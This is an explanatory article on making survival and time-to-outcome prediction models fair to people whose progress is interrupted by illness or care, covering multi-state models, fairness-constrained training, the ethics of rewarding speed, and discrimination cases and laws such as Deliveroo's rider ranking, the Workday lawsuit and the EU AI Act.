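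Waiting eight years for outcomes makes the data out of date. In 2026, an eight-year label is available only for students who enrolled in 2018 or earlier. If the college introduces a bursary for carers this year, it will not know the full effect on eight-year completion until 2034. A survival model can include newer students as censored, but their records contain nothing about years six to eight, so using the model means assuming that they will behave as older cohorts did. Meanwhile, the college could track credits earned per active term, which it knows within months, and check as each cohort finishes whether that measure predicts degree completion.

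### Modelling interruptions as events

When someone leaves for good, the model should treat the departure as a competing event. Jeanselme and colleagues tested this correction on the Framingham heart data. With their best model, it narrowed the difference in prediction error between older and younger patients by 0.017 at one year, but by only 0.001 at ten. The correction did not help every model. Fine–Gray, the simplest competing-events model, was no more accurate than a Cox model that censored the deaths.

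Even a correct cumulative incidence is a poor measure of ability. As Plečko points out, a higher rate of one event necessarily lowers the cumulative incidence of the others. Suppose two groups of students graduate at the same rate while enrolled, but students in one group more often leave for good to care for someone. A smaller share of that group will graduate. An institution interested in ability should compare the hazards of graduating, which are equal in this example.

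A multi-state model is a better description when people can return after an interruption. Its simplest form has three states (active, interrupted and finished) and three rates at which people move between them.

| Move | Rate | Decision it should inform |
|---|---|---|
| Active to finished | α | Choosing people by ability |
| Active to interrupted | λ | Offering help that prevents breaks |
| Interrupted to active | ρ | Offering help with returning |

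If *P*ₐ, *P*ᵢ and *P*_f are the probabilities of being in each state, they change over time as follows:

d*P*ₐ/d*t* = −(α + λ)*P*ₐ + ρ*P*ᵢ

d*P*ᵢ/d*t* = λ*P*ₐ − ρ*P*ᵢ

d*P*_f/d*t* = α*P*ₐ.

With constant rates, a person who starts in the active state takes (1/α)(1 + λ/ρ) months on average to reach the outcome. The first factor is the average active time, and the second increases it to include time spent on breaks.

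Suppose Rosa, a jobseeker, has an α of 0.25 a month. On average, she has to stop searching to provide care once in every ten months of searching, for about three months each time, so λ is 0.1 and ρ is one third. She takes an average of 5.2 months to find a job, including four months of active searching. Viktor never has to stop, but his α is 0.19, so he takes about as long. A model of elapsed time would give them almost the same chance of finding work within seven months, 0.75 for Rosa and 0.74 for Viktor. The multi-state model shows that Rosa finds work faster while she is searching and that respite care would help her, while Viktor needs help with his applications.

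A decision about merit should be based on α. But an employer who must fill a job by March needs all three rates, because they determine when someone will be available.

The model can also estimate a separate α for people who have returned from a break. If Ines's hazard had fallen from 0.25 to 0.22 because her skills had faded, this α would capture the loss separately from the three months she was away. But the model needs a dated record of every stop and return, and estimates of ρ will be rough where few people have returned. If some people leave permanently, the model needs a fourth state for them.

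### Weighting for people who disappear

When records end early (censoring) for reasons related to the outcome, analysts can reweight the people who remain, as they do for the concordance index. Lillelund and colleagues note that weights based only on time are not enough if censoring depends on people's characteristics, such as whether they are carers.

Such weights work only if the recorded characteristics explain the link between leaving and the outcome, and the analyst has modelled that link correctly. *DNNSurv* (2019), which introduces a neural network for survival prediction, states the second condition when it says that its weighted estimate is approximately unbiased if the model of censoring is correct. Some people similar to those who left must also remain. If every student with a severely disabled child leaves, no weight can make the other students represent them. If ten remaining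 carers represent 100, the estimate is about as uncertain as any other based on ten people.

Weights therefore work best for records that end because of a transfer or a change of database. For absences like Nadia's, the institution has to trace at least a sample of the people who left.

### Predicting what help would change

A programme meant to help people should predict the difference its help would make, which is the outcome with help minus the outcome without it. Suppose an employment service can offer either respite care, which would free Ines to search from the first day, or training that raises anyone's hazard by half while they search. The table shows each person's chance of finding work within seven months.

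| | No help | Respite care | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Karl | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

If each programme has one place, Ines should get the respite care and Karl the training. Achterhold and colleagues cite Körtner and Bach (2023), who show that an employment service can assign programmes by their effectiveness while still accounting for differences in jobseekers' starting risks.

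The data for such predictions are harder to collect, because nobody can observe the same person with and without help. The service has to assign some places at random, or compare people who got help with similar people who did not, as WIFO did to test the assumptions behind AMAS. The service may also find that some people in great need gain little from anything on offer, and then have to decide whether to help them anyway or develop something better.

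Speed can be a legitimate part of the target in this case. Ines would almost certainly find work within 24 months with or without respite care (the probability is 0.998 with it and 0.995 without), so a label that records only whether she found work in that period would show almost no benefit from the care. But the care would give her about three more months in work, which matter to her.

### Training a model to treat groups more equally

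Most research on fair survival models keeps the target unchanged and alters how a model learns to predict it. Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train models to reduce error on the worst-predicted subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share of the population. In practice, the method ignores errors below a threshold and concentrates on the largest ones. The developer does not have to specify which groups matter, which helps when nobody has recorded who took a break.

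The method reduced concordance imparity, the difference between groups in ranking accuracy, by very different amounts.

| Data and groups | Imparity before (points) | Imparity after (points) | Concordance before | Concordance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people in Minnesota, by age | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Severely ill hospital patients, by sex | 1.43 | 0.44 | 0.603 | 0.573 |
| Breast cancer patients, by race | 2.52 | 2.31 | 0.703 | 0.693 |

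These results are for a Cox model. A second version of the method brought the imparity for the hospital patients down to 0.39 points but doubled the error in their predicted probabilities. Improving one fairness measure could worsen another. Hu and Chen tuned a neural network on the Minnesota data to make its predictions for the two age groups more alike. The predictions became almost identical by that measure, but the imparity rose from 0.29 to 2.43 points.

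*Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization* (Do, Chang and colleagues, 2023) penalises a model if its predicted times reveal which group a person belongs to. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero if they are unrelated. The model minimises its usual prediction loss plus γ times the mutual information between group and predicted time. A larger γ makes predictions more similar across groups, but with a greater risk of reducing accuracy.

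A third method, which Rahman and Purushotham (2022) developed for fair survival prediction, first replaces each person's partly known outcome with a number called a pseudo-value. With *n* people, person *i*'s pseudo-value at time *t* is

*n* × *S*(*t*) − (*n* − 1) × *S*₋ᵢ(*t*),

where *S*₋ᵢ is the survival estimate without that person. For the five students in the first example, the estimated chance of not having finished by year four was 0.5. Adam and Bea, who had finished, get pseudo-values of −0.17. Ruth and Dev, who had not, get 1.17, and Chen, whose outcome is unknown, gets 0.5. Every student now has a number, so the developer can train an ordinary model on the five numbers and add a penalty for treating groups differently.

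Do and colleagues compared all three methods on the same data. The table shows the change from the corresponding model without a fairness method.

| Method and data | Difference between groups' predicted survival | Difference between groups' prediction error | Overall prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, Minnesota | −71% | −30% | +1% |
| Mutual information, Framingham | −4% | −2% | 0% |
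| Mutual information, hospital patients | −23% | −2% | +1% |
| Pseudo-values, Minnesota | −50% | −9% | 0% |
| Pseudo-values, Framingham | −23% | 0% | 0% |
| Pseudo-values, hospital patients | −31% | −3% | +2% |
| Worst-case training, Minnesota | −51% | −15% | +14% |
| Worst-case training, Framingham | −50% | +4% | +14% |
| Worst-case training, hospital patients | −27% | +6% | +38% |

The groups are women and men in the first two datasets and racial groups in the third. All three methods made predictions more similar across groups, but outside the Minnesota data they hardly reduced the difference in accuracy, and worst-case training increased it. Do and colleagues suspect that worst-case training did badly because their version adjusted people's relative hazards without accounting for the baseline hazard they share. They developed the mutual-information method, so an independent comparison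 would be stronger evidence.

In *The Boundaries of Fair AI in Medical Image Prognosis*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 20,000 models to test five fairness methods on predictions from medical images. None consistently beat a model trained without a fairness method. On brain scans, worst-case training cut the difference in concordance between the sexes by 75%, but increased the difference in a related measure of ranking by 24%. The methods helped most where the groups' data differed a lot, and sometimes made matters worse where the data differed little.

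#### Why fair training does not repair a wrong target

If the label is elapsed time, worst-case training improves a model's predictions of elapsed time for the people it predicts worst. For Ines, the best possible result is that the model accurately predicts 0.63. Pseudo-values have the same limit. Ruth's pseudo-value is 1.17, the same as Dev's, because she had no degree at year four.

A mutual-information penalty looks more promising because it would push the predicted times of people with and without breaks closer together, but it could still rank people who needed less study behind those who needed more. Among the six trainees in the audit, the three who had each been away for five months finished 3.3 months later on average than the others. Making their predicted times 3.3 months earlier equalises the group averages, but it still puts Dina behind Alma and Emil behind Boris, although Dina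 and Emil, who took breaks, each needed a month less study than the person ahead of them. If the breaks had differed in length, a single shift would have been too large for some people and too small for others.

Pham and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap in a model's error between groups, which helps to explain this. One part of the limit depends on whether people with the same characteristics have the same outcomes in every group, and making the groups look alike to the model cannot reduce that part. It is large here because Ruth and Bea have the same marks but different elapsed times. It shrinks on the active clock, where their times are the same.

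Methods that aim to treat similar individuals similarly have a related difficulty. Zhang and colleagues' method compares people using a measure of similarity that someone usually has to supply in advance. Ruth resembles a slow student if that measure includes years since enrolment, but she resembles Bea if it includes years of study.

Fair training is still useful after the target is corrected, because a model can predict active time less accurately for one group than for another.

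### Proof, privacy and false claims

An active clock gives staff a reason to ask people why they were away. Some people would rather lose a place than tell an employer about a psychiatric illness or a prison sentence. Others will have no documents, because people who care for relatives rarely get a certificate for it. Staff then have to settle disputes about how ill someone was, or whether a grandmother counts as a dependant.

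When some applicants explain a gap, it can hurt those who don't. Suppose 100 applicants each have a three-month gap. Seventy were ill or caring for someone and have a 0.83 chance on the active clock. The other 30 had no such reason and have a 0.63 chance. If nobody explains the gap, the company's best estimate for each applicant is 0.77. If 50 of the 70 send proof, the best estimate for each of the other 50 falls to 0.71, even though 20 of them were also ill or caring for someone.

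People can also benefit from false claims. If Karl says he spent three months looking after a relative when he was really job-hunting, the company leaves his window open for ten months. His chance rises to 0.76, and he takes a place that should have gone to someone else. A college judged on active time could also cheat, by persuading struggling students to go on leave before they fail, which would stop their clocks and protect its completion rate.

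Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. An office separate from the decision-makers could check the documents and pass on only a number of months. Employers could ask every applicant for years of experience instead of dates, as the CVs in the British field experiment did, which gives a rough active clock without asking anyone for a reason. *Fair Federated Survival Analysis* (Rahman and Purushotham, 2025) describes how institutions can train a fair survival model together without exchanging sensitive records. Each institution would still have to collect the reasons if the model needed them.

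Giving everyone the same extension means no one has to answer questions, but it also gives time to people who lost none. Tom's score, for example, rises from 0.83 to 0.92 in the ten-month window. This doesn't harm Ines if the company has a fixed standard and enough places. But when people compete, the extension can leave those who needed it no better off, or even worse off. This seems to have happened to women in American economics departments that gave all new parents an extra year before tenure.

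Finally, counting only active time discards information that some delays contain. A student may take sick leave because of stress after failing two courses, and the failures are evidence about her chances even if the illness was real. The institution can check whether breaks predict slower progress by comparing returners with other people at the same stage. If returners make slower progress per active month, the model can use the break as an input without counting the absence itself as slowness. The model should not treat all breaks alike, because the average for returners would then lower Ruth's score for other people's difficulties.

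### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Remedy | Data needed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time used to judge ability | Active clock | Dates of absences and size of slowdowns | Disclosure, disputes and false claims; too little credit for restarts |
| Window too short | Longer window or cure model | Outcomes followed until few more occur | Old data and slow feedback |
| Temporary break coded as final | Multi-state model | Dates of every stop and return | Rough estimates where few people return |
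| Final departure coded as censoring | Competing-events model | Dates and reasons for leaving | Lower scores for groups that leave more often |
| Informative censoring | Weights, and tracing people who left | Characteristics that explain who leaves | Causes that nobody recorded |
| Help allocated by predicted speed | Prediction of benefit | Results for similar people with and without help | No help for people in need who gain little |
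| Less accurate predictions for one group | Fairness-constrained training | A corrected target and, for some methods, group membership | Gains on one measure and losses on another |

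## When is it fair and lawful to reward speed?

Correcting a target makes sense only if the institution was wrong to reward speed, and sometimes rewarding speed is right. For example, a health service hiring nurses for an eight-week vaccination campaign during an outbreak has good reason to reward speed, because the campaign depends on it. Speed is incidental to the work of a county archive, so the archive has less reason to reward it when hiring an archivist for a post that may last 20 years.

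### The case for speed

Delay can be harmful. In an eight-week vaccination campaign, a nurse who vaccinates 200 people a week will reach 1,600, but only 1,000 if she has to spend three of those weeks looking after her mother. The other 600 may catch the disease while they wait. An archivist who starts three months late misses about 1% of a 20-year post. Because of the delay, the health service has a strong reason to prefer someone else, but the archive has hardly any.

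Finishing quickly can also be evidence of skill, but the strength of that evidence depends on why finishing times differ. Suppose graduates' study time has a standard deviation of six months, their time away has a standard deviation of eight months, and the two are unrelated. Study time then accounts for 36/(36 + 64), or 36%, of the variance in calendar time to graduation. Ability accounts for less than that, because people also study slowly for other reasons. The health service would learn more by timing a nurse preparing and giving an injection, and the archive by checking whether an applicant catalogues documents correctly.

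Rewarding slow and fast people equally can harm others who are waiting. While Edith spent 12 days in hospital waiting for carers, another patient could have used her bed. Finding her a carer would have freed the bed, but giving her a lower score would not. When an institution can shorten a delay, the harm to others is a reason to shorten it. That harm is a reason to give the person a lower score only when nobody can shorten the delay, as may be true of the nurse whose mother is ill.

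### The case against

Many egalitarian philosophers hold that people should not be worse off because of bad luck they could not have avoided. Ruth did not choose her father's stroke. If the archive marks her down for taking five years over her degree, it leaves her worse off because of that bad luck and gains almost nothing. The nurse's bad luck is just as undeserved, but so is that of the 600 people who would go without a vaccine. This argument therefore does not settle who should get the job.

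It also gives weak protection to carers, because care is often partly a choice. Ruth could have left her father with a relative, and most people choose to have children. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that a theory that compensates people only for bad luck would abandon those who choose to look after others. She also objected to having officials judge whose misfortune is genuine, as an active clock can require them to do.

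A better argument for carers is that other people benefit from their work. Eva Feder Kittay argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that everyone depends on care at some point, and that society therefore owes support to the people who provide it. An archive that hired only people without breaks would benefit from other people's caring while adding to the disadvantages they face because of it. A small employer could reply that society as a whole owes this support and should provide it through public care services and paid leave. In the vaccination campaign, paying someone to look after the nurse's mother would meet both needs. The argument does not apply to someone whose gap came from illness or prison.

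Disability scholars question the standard pace. In *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013), Alison Kafer uses "crip time", a term from disabled people's communities, to argue that expectations of how long things take are based on particular minds and bodies. On this view, an active clock does not go far enough. It counts Dev's half-time year of study as half a year, but it still measures him against the pace of a healthy full-time student and may require him to prove that he was ill. The archive would have to explain what finishing a degree in four years rather than six shows.

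This criticism is weaker against the campaign's deadline, which depends on the outbreak rather than convention. It still applies to how the health service organises the work, since two half-time nurses could vaccinate as many people as one full-time nurse. Institutions need some standard durations to plan courses and budgets, so the criticism is a reason to justify deadlines rather than abolish them all.

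Under these arguments, the health service may prefer a nurse who is free for all eight weeks, provided it has first considered part-time work and help with care, but the archive has no good reason to consider how long anyone's degree took. Many cases fall between these two, including Sofia's. Her illness cost her lender a small sum, which could justify charging her interest for the months she missed, but not treating her like Paul, who stopped paying for good.

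### When a neutral rule becomes discrimination

Discrimination law also requires a good justification for a rule, but only if the rule disadvantages a protected group, such as women or disabled people. Using such a rule without justification is called indirect discrimination in European law and disparate impact in American law. Like the old effects test for lenders, neither traditionally requires proof of intent.

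Suppose a filter that rejects applicants with more than six months out of work excludes 30% of women and 10% of men. Women then pass at 0.78 times the rate of men (70% against 90%). Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths is evidence of disparate impact. If the filter rejected 25% of women, the ratio would be 0.83, although women would still be two and a half times as likely as men to be rejected. Courts therefore also consider whether a difference is too large to be due to chance.

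In an American case, applicants must first show that a particular practice caused the difference. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicants can still win by identifying an equally effective, less harmful practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

Charlotte Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the basic question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. From 2021 to 2025, she chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American employment discrimination law. In one case from that period, a trucking company had rejected women because of a test it could not show was related to the job, though many of them had already done such work successfully.

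A gap filter could fail for the same reason, because there seems to be no published study showing that people with gaps do their jobs worse. Applicants could also propose a skills test instead. The health service would find it much easier to justify requiring nurses to be available for eight particular weeks.

Under European Union law, a rule that disadvantages a protected group must have a legitimate aim and be an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this test to several rules about time.

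- In *HK Danmark* (2013), it considered a Danish law that let employers dismiss staff at one month's notice after 120 days of paid sick leave in a year. Disabled people are more likely to reach 120 days, so the law could be discriminatory unless it was justified.
- In *Cadman* (2006), it held that employers can generally pay more for long service, because experience usually improves people's work. An employer has to justify this in detail only if a worker raises serious doubts about whether it is true of the job.
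- In *Nimz* (1991), it considered a German agreement that counted some part-time workers' years of service as half-years when deciding on promotion. Most of those workers were women, so the employer had to show how the experience gained in the job depended on hours worked.

*Nimz* shows that an active clock can itself be discriminatory. Counting a half-time year as half a year helps Dev when a college measures how fast he learns, but it can hurt a part-time worker when an employer measures her experience.

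### The duty to accommodate disability

A successful claim of indirect discrimination usually changes a rule for everyone, whereas a duty to accommodate requires the employer to adjust the rule for an individual disabled person, unless the adjustment would be too great a burden. That person does not need statistics about a group to request the adjustment. For example, the archive might have to give an applicant with chronic fatigue extra time in a cataloguing test. American employers generally do not have to lower a production standard that they apply to everyone in a job, so the duty gives less protection where speed is essential.

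Applicants usually have to ask for an adjustment. They have little chance to do so if software rejects them before they know it measures gaps.

British law also bars employers from treating a disabled person unfavourably because of something that arises from the disability, such as a long absence, unless they can justify the treatment. The rule does not apply if the employer did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have known.

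### Which interruptions the law leaves out

The table shows the main grounds on which someone might challenge an employer's rule about time.

| Reason for interruption | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and childbirth | Sex, with a duty to accommodate | Sex |
| Caring for a child | Sex, if the rule disadvantages women | The same, plus protection for workers who take parental leave |
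| Caring for a disabled relative | Association with a disabled person, but no duty to accommodate | Association with a disabled person, with a duty to accommodate |
| Disability or lasting illness | Disability, with a duty to accommodate | The same |
| Brief illness | Usually none | Usually none |
| Imprisonment | Race, if the rule disadvantages a racial group | The same |
| Displacement | Race or national origin | Race or ethnic origin, but not nationality |
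| Unemployment or travel | Usually none | Usually none |

The European duty towards carers comes from *Bervidi* (2025), where the Court of Justice held that an employer may have to adjust the work of a parent who looks after a disabled child. A father who takes a career break to raise a healthy child has a weaker claim than a mother with the same gap, because rules that penalise gaps don't usually disadvantage men as a group.

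Legal protection has more gaps outside employment. EU law on disability discrimination does not cover most services, so a borrower who falls ill must rely on national law. In the United States, the surviving claims over nH Predict concern insurance contracts, not discrimination.

### Deliveroo's blind ranking

The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* of 31 December 2020 considers a ranking of Deliveroo riders in Italy that ignored the reasons for their absences. Until November 2020, riders could book the following week's delivery sessions on Mondays. The order explains that the 15% with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m.

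One statistic, reliability, depended on how often a rider failed to log in within the first 15 minutes of a booked session. A rider who missed a session because her child had a fever therefore lost as much reliability as one who overslept. The other statistic, participation, depended on how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday.

*Discriminazioni algoritmiche e tutela dei lavoratori* (Borzaga and Mazzetti, 2022) reports that riders who booked at 11 a.m. could get up to 40 hours of work a week, while those who booked at 5 p.m. might get only two. A poor score may also have been hard to improve, because by 5 p.m. other riders could already have taken the weekend evening sessions that raised participation.

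Three trade unions sued Deliveroo, which replied that booking was optional and that riders could cancel until a session began without affecting their statistics. It also argued that the case was pointless because it had stopped using the system. The judge disagreed, since the unions still wanted damages and a finding of discrimination. The unions had to present facts that suggested discrimination, but they did not have to name any rider who had suffered. Deliveroo then had to disprove the discrimination.

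The judge found indirect discrimination. She objected that the system treated trivial absences the same as absences for strikes, illness, disability or care (quoted in Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale*, 2021). Deliveroo already made exceptions for injuries at work and faults in its own platform, so it could have considered other reasons too, but chose not to. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 (mind, 2021).

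Marzia Barbera's *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) describes the ruling as probably the first in Europe on discrimination by algorithms. But it came from a lower court after a summary procedure, and the claim succeeded because the ranking penalised strikers, whom Italian law protects under the heading of personal beliefs. Borzaga and Mazzetti note that the judge's reasoning extends to illness and injury, but a carer or a sick rider would still need a separate legal ground.

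### What remains of disparate impact in the United States

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order required agencies to give such cases low priority. That September, the EEOC decided to close its pending disparate-impact cases.

In June 2026, the Justice Department went further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the department would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. A six-month gap filter would probably pass this test, because an employer could plausibly claim that skills fade.

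The department argues that the older approach pressures employers to make decisions based on race. Burrows replies that the law protects every group equally and allows any requirement truly related to the job, unless a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The government has also withdrawn specific protections. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department will no longer treat school policies as discriminatory because of their effects alone. In October 2026, the EEOC rescinded 2012 guidance that warned employers against blanket bans on people with criminal records. Former prisoners often have gaps in their work history as well as convictions, though the guidance addressed only convictions.

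Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and neither the order nor the department's opinion can repeal a statute. Workers can still sue employers, though they now have less help from the EEOC, and courts do not have to accept the department's view. Many state laws and the federal duty to accommodate disability remain in force. Borrowers have lost more protection than workers, because Regulation B no longer includes the effects test.

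### The case against Workday

A lawsuit against Workday could determine who is responsible for a discriminatory score. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's recruitment software. *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (WSB-TV, 2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Workday lost another attempt to have claims dismissed in June 2026.

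Lin provisionally approved a collective claim about age in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject those classes and break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

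The case is not about career gaps, but if suppliers can be liable, applicants could use a single lawsuit to challenge a gap filter used by hundreds of employers. They would still need evidence, and hiring records rarely include the reason someone was out of work. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 the state of Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

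### What the EU's AI Act will require

The systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk include software that filters job applications, allocates work according to people's behaviour, assesses creditworthiness or helps public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A ranking like Deliveroo's could fall into this category.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. They will also have to state what they assume the data measure. A company that trained a hiring model on time to promotion would therefore have to consider whether that time represents ability. The Act does not forbid the company from rewarding speed, or require it to subtract time spent on leave.

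Before using these systems, public bodies and lenders will generally have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. People will have a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them.

An amending regulation postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also gives organisations more scope to process sensitive data to look for bias, which could help a provider test whether its system penalises illness. Until the duties apply, people in Europe must rely mainly on discrimination and data-protection law. The unions in Bologna won their case under discrimination law, but Austria's data protection authority lost its data-protection case against AMAS.
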